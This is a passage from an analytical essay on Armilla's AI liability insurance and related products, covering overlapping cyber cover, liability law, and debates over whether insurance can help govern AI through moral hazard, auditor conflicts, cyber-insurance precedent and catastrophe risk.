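In January 2026, Armilla raised the policy's aggregate limit, the most it pays for all claims during its term, to as much as US$25 million per company (Armilla, 2026). Each model has a limit of up to US$5 million. A retailer with one insured chatbot could therefore recover no more than US$5 million, and a company would need large claims involving at least five models to use the full US$25 million. Legal costs appear to count towards the limit.

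The expanded policy explicitly covers mistakes by AI agents, such as making a wrong decision or failing to pass a problem to a human. It also covers property damage, accidental disclosure of private data without a security breach, and the cost of regulatory investigations, including fines where the law allows them to be insured. The regulatory coverage can apply to investigations under laws such as the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI Act.

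Armilla calls this "all risks" cover. In insurance, the term normally means a policy that pays for every loss within its general scope unless an exclusion applies, so its value depends on the exclusions. The January announcement does not list them, and Armilla says the descriptions on its website do not amend or supplement the policy.

The warranty's exclusions give some idea of what the liability policy might exclude. In a sample term sheet, One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024), they include cyberattacks, system outages, use on data unlike the test data, and changes by the vendor that alter the model's performance. The last exclusion would leave one of the most likely causes of a decline in performance uncovered. The liability policy is a different contract and may not have the same exclusions.

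Armilla's descriptions since the expansion suggest that payment still depends on the AI system underperforming, at least for some claims. The January announcement lists losses from "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance" as covered, which could mean that a hallucination is enough for a claim without any measured decline in performance. But the page on affirmative insurance ties nearly every kind of cover to an "underperforming" system, and treats errors and hallucinations as examples of underperformance.

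Armilla AI's main page for the policy gives the most specific evidence, in an illustrative claim. A procurement firm's policy sets an order-accuracy "Model Metric" for its AI agent. The agent falls below it and places orders with the wrong suppliers. The firm's clients claim their extra costs, and the policy covers the claim. The capital letters suggest a defined term. If so, the parties now write at least some thresholds into the policy, which should prevent many arguments about what the insurer expected. The page's example of the retailer's chatbot mentions no metric, so a buyer with a similar chatbot would need to find out whether its policy sets one.

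### Losses that fit more than one policy

When an AI failure also involves a cyberattack or a faulty technology service, several insurers can each argue that another should pay. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four types of AI loss that would involve different policies, including a deepfake payment fraud and a defective output that harms someone else. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they did not specify which policy should pay for each.

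Existing insurance may also cover some of the same losses as Armilla's policy. Daniel Woods, a researcher at the cyber insurer Coalition, said in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that companies with errors and omissions cover may be able to claim for some incorrect chatbot outputs. A company with a generous errors and omissions policy could be paying twice for some of the same protection.

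Chaucer and Armilla responded in February 2026 with Vanguard AI, which combines Chaucer's cyber and technology errors and omissions insurance with a separate Armilla policy. Armilla (2026) explained that Chaucer's part pays first for security breaches, outages and failed technology services, while Armilla's covers harmful AI behaviour without a cyber event. Each part has its own limit, so a large AI claim does not use up the cyber cover. Rules agreed in advance divide mixed claims according to the harm.

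Suppose an attacker tricks a company's AI agent into sending customers' files to a stranger. The customers sue over the disclosure, and some also lose money because the agent gave them false account information. Without rules for which policy covers each loss, the cyber insurer could blame the agent and the AI insurer could blame the attacker. Ramakrishnan said the coverage's structure lets policyholders "avoid post-loss debates" over which policy covers an AI failure.

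The arrangement should help, partly because Chaucer is an insurer on both policies and has less to gain from shifting a claim from one to the other. It doesn't help a company that buys its cyber insurance elsewhere, and it doesn't settle whether the AI underperformed.

### Claims and competitors

Armilla's announcements and coverage pages describe no paid claims under the liability policy, so they don't show how the insurers apply the trigger in practice. The examples on its main page are labelled illustrative, and the named clients there praise its warranty or its assessments. In October 2026, Doyle of Marsh described "very limited claim activity to date" in the wider market. The policy was less than two years old by then, and lawsuits can take longer than that to settle, so the absence of published claims does not show that it rarely pays.

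The kinds of lawsuits being filed may be another reason. RAND found that 150 of 249 generative AI suits in one database alleged intellectual property violations or improper training by developers. Armilla's published coverage lists include defamation and trade secrets but not copyright infringement.

Competitors' policies have different triggers. Munich Re's pays when a model misses an agreed performance measure, while Testudo, which began underwriting in January 2026, pays in response to litigation. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with its own standard and audits, as Fortune (2025) reported, and offers up to US$50 million, twice Armilla's limit. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small American businesses that use AI agents. It covers a business's own losses as well as claims by others, and can be triggered by inaccurate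 outputs as well as drift, according to Bacudo (2026) in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*. It might cover losses from an error like Ramakrishnan's extra zero.

Leung and colleagues compared such products against 55 AI threats. They judged that AIUC publicly claims to cover 44 of them, Armilla 30 and Testudo 22. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a public description named it or used wording broad enough to include it, so these figures measure what the companies advertise.

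Armilla calls its April 2025 policy "the first affirmative AI Liability Insurance policy". Coalition and AXA XL added AI cover to existing cyber policies in 2024, which does not contradict the claim if it refers only to standalone policies. But Leung and colleagues also list an AI insurance product for technology start-ups that Vouch, another specialist agency, launched in 2024.

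## Who should answer for AI failures, and can insurance help to govern AI?

Ramakrishnan has often described who loses money when AI fails, but he has said little about who should. In Armilla Assurance's 2023 launch announcement for the warranty, he said that companies were deploying vendors' AI products "while absorbing the risk of these models". He said more bluntly in Insurtech Insights' *Armilla AI Raises US$4.5 Million Seed Funding Round to Mitigate AI Risks* that if one of those products breaks down, "it's the enterprise that takes the hit".

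Similarly, he told Drabik in 2025 that AI's inevitable failures raise a question of liability that could devastate a small business, but he did not answer it. He also takes no position in Armilla AI's *Emerging AI Models Challenge Liability Law With Little Precedent* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article in which lawyers and analysts discuss how hard it is to decide whether the developer, the data supplier or the user is to blame for a harmful output. Ramakrishnan says only that a generative model is certain to make a mistake at some point.

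His account of who bears the loss now is mostly right. The British law firm Weightmans expects the operator of an AI tool to be liable under existing law in most cases, much as the driver of a delivery truck, rather than its manufacturer, usually answers for an accident. The operator may then struggle to recover the money from its vendor. According to Steep's *Unlimited Liability*, the law as of early 2026 did not generally make AI vendors automatically liable for wrong outputs, and a claimant typically had to show negligence. Greg Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, told Bloomberg Law that negligence is hard to show when nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular output.

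Contracts can change who pays for an AI failure. Grant Worden, a partner at the law firm Torys, told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that his firm advises clients to negotiate protections into their contracts with technology suppliers. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed uncapped indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses without limit, in its 2026 share prospectus, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. A company that gets an indemnity from its vendor passes much of the risk back. Ramakrishnan's description therefore fits smaller buyers best, because they have the least power to negotiate.

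Armilla sells to both vendors and users of AI, so it can do business whoever is liable, as long as someone is. In Armilla AI's *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI boom*, another reprinted article, Ramakrishnan said demand for AI insurance "will take off" if even a few of the more than 200 American lawsuits over AI lead to big payouts.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for relying mainly on lawsuits to control the risks of the most advanced AI systems. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares lawsuits with two alternatives. A government could give companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure, or it could set up a fund that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. If companies had immunity, they would need Armilla's liability policy less and its assessments more.

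### His comments on regulation

Ramakrishnan has discussed regulation in public several times without committing to much. The description of the AI-First Business Podcast's *When AI Goes Wrong* (2024) lists "Top-down regulations vs. bottom-up ethical AI" among the topics of his interview but does not include which he preferred.

A month later he interviewed Var Shankar, the executive director of the Responsible AI Institute, on Armilla's podcast. They compared the EU's AI Act with "the more relaxed US approach", the ISO 42001 standard and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, according to Armilla AI's *Decoding AI Ethics and Governance with Var Shankar* (2024). The summary stresses that companies should align their practices with new rules, which doesn't show whether Ramakrishnan thinks those rules are too strict or too weak. Armilla also took part in the consultation for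 a policy note on the AI Act from FERMA, a European federation of risk managers.

His colleague Philip Dawson has been more direct, saying in *Leaders in Responsible AI* (Dawson, 2024) that market incentives, such as the demands large companies make of their suppliers, drive responsible AI "much more than regulation". Ramakrishnan's business is consistent with Dawson's view.

The rules they discussed mostly cover how companies build and use AI, and barely address who compensates a victim. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk ones, with fines for violations. Its duties take effect in stages. Those for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. ISO 42001 is a voluntary standard, and companies can get certified to it. ISACA's *ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act* explains that the Act defines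 what companies must achieve and the standard describes a management system for achieving it.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI win compensation. It later withdrew the proposal, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive did become law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules. Cloud Security Alliance's *The EU AI Act and SMB Compliance* described this change while the directive was still a proposal. The directive moves some losses from the users of AI to its makers, but it compensates individuals for injury, property damage and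 lost data, not for purely financial losses. A customer who loses money because a retailer's chatbot invented a refund policy would have to claim under other law, probably against the retailer.

In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and in 2025 postponed its start from February to June 2026. Under the 2024 text, only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, and victims could not sue under it.

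Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all pending bills (McInnes Cooper, *The Demise Of The Artificial Intelligence And Data Act (AIDA)*, 2025). Ramakrishnan appears to have made no public comment on it. In autumn 2025, Canada still had no federal law regulating AI, according to Torys (2025), and companies had to follow a mix of privacy, contract, human rights and other laws.

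### How an insurer could make AI safer

An insurer can influence a company that needs its cover. Suppose the retailer with the chatbot cannot win a large contract without proof of AI insurance. An insurer could refuse to cover the chatbot until the retailer fixes it, charge less if the chatbot tests well, or require a person to check its answers about refunds. After paying claims from many retailers, the insurer could also work out which precautions prevent losses and tell its other customers.

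Ramakrishnan clearly supports the first two steps, at least as underwriting, since he tests a model before covering it and bases the price on its probability of failure. He makes large claims for this approach, calling the warranty a likely "catalyst for a new era in responsible AI". In InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance*, he described Armilla's mission as making "AI safer for everyone".

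The fuller theory of insurance as a form of governance comes mostly from other people. In *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (2026), Dawson and Wahl, two of Ramakrishnan's colleagues, argue that underwriting "rewards prevention" by turning test results into prices and terms. They draw on a paper in which Miranda Bogen and Tina Park predict that the precautions companies take to get and keep cover will shape the field of AI. Flo and Rudolf considered starting a company based on a similar idea, as they describe in *Investigating an insurance-for-AI startup*. They spoke to 15 people in the insurance industry and interviewed 20 potential customers, then decided not to go ahead, although they still thought the idea promising.

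Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, studied the question by talking to people in the industry. According to the summary in Armilla AI's *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (2025), Lior's report for the insurance broker WTW found that insurers affect their customers' behaviour through underwriting criteria, claims handling and help with preventing losses. It also found that regulation affects insurers. The AI Act's risk categories help them decide what to cover, and its high fines lead to stricter terms and higher premiums.

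Researchers at AIUC, an insurance company that competes with Armilla, go further in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They argue that insurers can spread good practice, pay for safety research and carry out audits, and that markets can adapt to AI faster than governments can.

### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose the retailer's chatbot causes $100,000 of harm to customers in an average year, and spending $30,000 on better testing would cut that to $40,000. The table shows what the retailer itself would save by paying for the tests.

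| Situation | Retailer's saving | Does it pay for the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and customers recover all their losses | $60,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, with the same premium whether or not it tests | $0 | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium $50,000 lower if it tests | $50,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, and customers recover a fifth of their losses | $12,000 | No |

A premium that ignores safety removes the retailer's reason to test, and a well-designed discount only restores that reason. No discount can solve the problem in the last row, because the insurer would save just $12,000 in claims if the retailer tested and so could not afford a discount large enough to cover the $30,000 cost of testing. Weil and Arnold (2025) made the general point to a Californian policy group, writing that "insurance likely will not work without liability". Ramakrishnan's remark about demand taking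 off after big payouts also relies on insurance's dependence on liability.

Insurers can limit moral hazard through deductibles and required safeguards, as Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, mentions in *Managing AI Risks* (Wolff, 2026). If Armilla's policy pays only when a system performs worse than the insurer expected, it also limits moral hazard, because the insured company still pays for the errors the system was known to make. But the company has less reason to prevent a decline in performance, because the policy covers that.

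Cristian Trout, a research fellow at AIUC, accepts that moral hazard is real but thinks insurance can still reduce harm where companies were taking too little care to begin with. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) uses the example of a fireproof house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner has no financial reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Similarly, an AI developer pays the full cost of its safety research while its competitors share the results, so an insurer of several developers might have more reason to pay for it. This argument is about the companies that build the most advanced models and applies less to a retailer that uses one.

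### When the assessor also sells the insurance

Ivey's *Case Study* (2025) calls Armilla's audits "independent". Armilla does not build the systems it tests, but it has a conflict of interest because it also insures them. Managing general agents like Armilla usually earn commission on the premiums they bring in. If Armilla is paid this way, a lenient assessment could bring it income immediately and leave its insurers with the losses some years later.

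But this conflict is less serious over the long run, because Armilla could lose its authority to write policies if the insurers' losses were high, whereas an auditor that only collects a fee may lose nothing when a system it approved goes wrong. The conflict is most worrying in a product's early years, before many claims have arrived.

Outside auditors could help. Dawson and Wahl say Armilla uses third-party assessments and certificates in its underwriting. Armilla AI's *From Audit to Insurance* announced a partnership with Eticas, which audits AI systems. This partnership would be a real check if Eticas could fail a system without losing business from Armilla or its customers.

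### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for using insurance to govern AI, and the most detailed criticism of that idea draws on it. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and his co-author Wolff recall that in 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward companies for using them. The market grew, but in their view it did little to improve security.

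One reason was poor data. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so past losses did not predict future ones well. An unexpected surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, led insurers to double or triple some customers' premiums in 2019 and 2020.

Insurers also relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers could not measure security well, most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security therefore often didn't get a lower premium.

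Insurers learned less from claims than they might have. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that the lawyers provided by insurers after an attack sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because a plaintiff could use the information in court. This can save a liability insurer money without preventing any attacks.

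Schwarcz and Wolff write about AI insurance in general and do not mention Armilla. Their criticism of questionnaires applies less to a company that tests the actual system. They also accept that insurers may be able to predict failures in narrow, well-established uses of AI. Their example is performance guarantees, and Armilla's warranty is a product of that kind. But they expect brokers and customers to push insurers towards quick and undemanding assessments. Armilla's promise in 2023 of an assessment in "just a few hours" suggests that it was already under some of this pressure.

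Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of sending a form once a year, and they agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. He also argues that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply, so insurers can get data without waiting for accidents. Even a crude premium may help, because it rises as a company uses more AI and so discourages reckless expansion. Trout did the research before he joined AIUC, but AIUC has an interest in the conclusion. He mentions Armilla only in a list of start-ups.

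On this evidence, cyber insurers slowly spread a few basic precautions but rarely rewarded companies for doing more. AI insurers may struggle to spread even basic precautions, because there is less agreement about which ones work. The most useful lesson for Armilla in Trout's account would be to test continuously, since a single assessment, like a yearly questionnaire, can miss a later decline.

Both sides of this argument want governments to make companies report more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report risks and safeguards. These reports are of limited use to an insurer of ordinary business chatbots, because those chatbots mostly fail at companies the law does not cover.

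### Harms that nobody claims for

An insurer has little reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim. Wolff, discussing AI insurance generally, gives the example of disinformation, which may damage trust or influence an election, but nobody can say exactly whom it affected, how badly, or whether AI wrote it. But she thinks insurance could work well for self-driving cars, where nearly every crash produces an insurance report and insurers can study the causes.

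The problem also affects systems that Armilla might assess. One example is the home insurance bias against single women that Ramakrishnan described in 2021. A woman who received a high quote would not normally know that a model had treated her differently, so she would have no reason to sue. Armilla's test found bias that a lawsuit probably would not have revealed. For harms like this, the assessment does more good than the insurance, and it would help even if Armilla sold no policies.

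Regulators can partly fill the gap because they can investigate without waiting for a victim to complain. If a company faces a real risk of a costly discrimination investigation, an insurer that covers the cost has a reason to check for bias. In this case, insurance depends on regulation to work, which weakens any claim that insurance could replace regulation.

### Catastrophes

Some AI losses could be far too large for a policy like Armilla's, which has a limit of US$25 million. Anthropic's US$1.5 billion copyright settlement was 60 times that limit, and Sellers says the company's insurance did not fully pay for it. The NotPetya cyberattack cost about US$10 billion worldwide, roughly 400 times the limit. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

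The size of such a loss also weakens the incentive to prevent it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so further deaths would make no financial difference to the company. The essay proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to give developers a stronger reason to take care.

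Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophes, because an insurer with a great deal to lose would study the risk closely and inspect its customers. He points to nuclear power, where insurers estimated by the 1970s that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 by the government's. The insurers' estimate turned out to be about right.

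The comparison gives some reason to trust insurers' judgement, but nuclear insurers worked alongside strict public regulation. They also covered a technology that changed slowly, whereas an insurer of AI developers would have to revise its estimates with every new model.

The money would have to come from somewhere other than ordinary policies. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and an AI developer would pay them regularly, but they would lose some or all of the money they put up if a defined disaster happened. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers, through which AI developers would insure one another and agree on safety standards.

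These proposals are for the companies that build the most powerful models, whereas Armilla mainly insures businesses that sell or use particular AI products. The threat of catastrophe is therefore a stronger objection to governing AI through insurance than to Ramakrishnan's policy. Even a mutual would need the largest developers to join. Trout expects that without a mutual, they would probably insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do.
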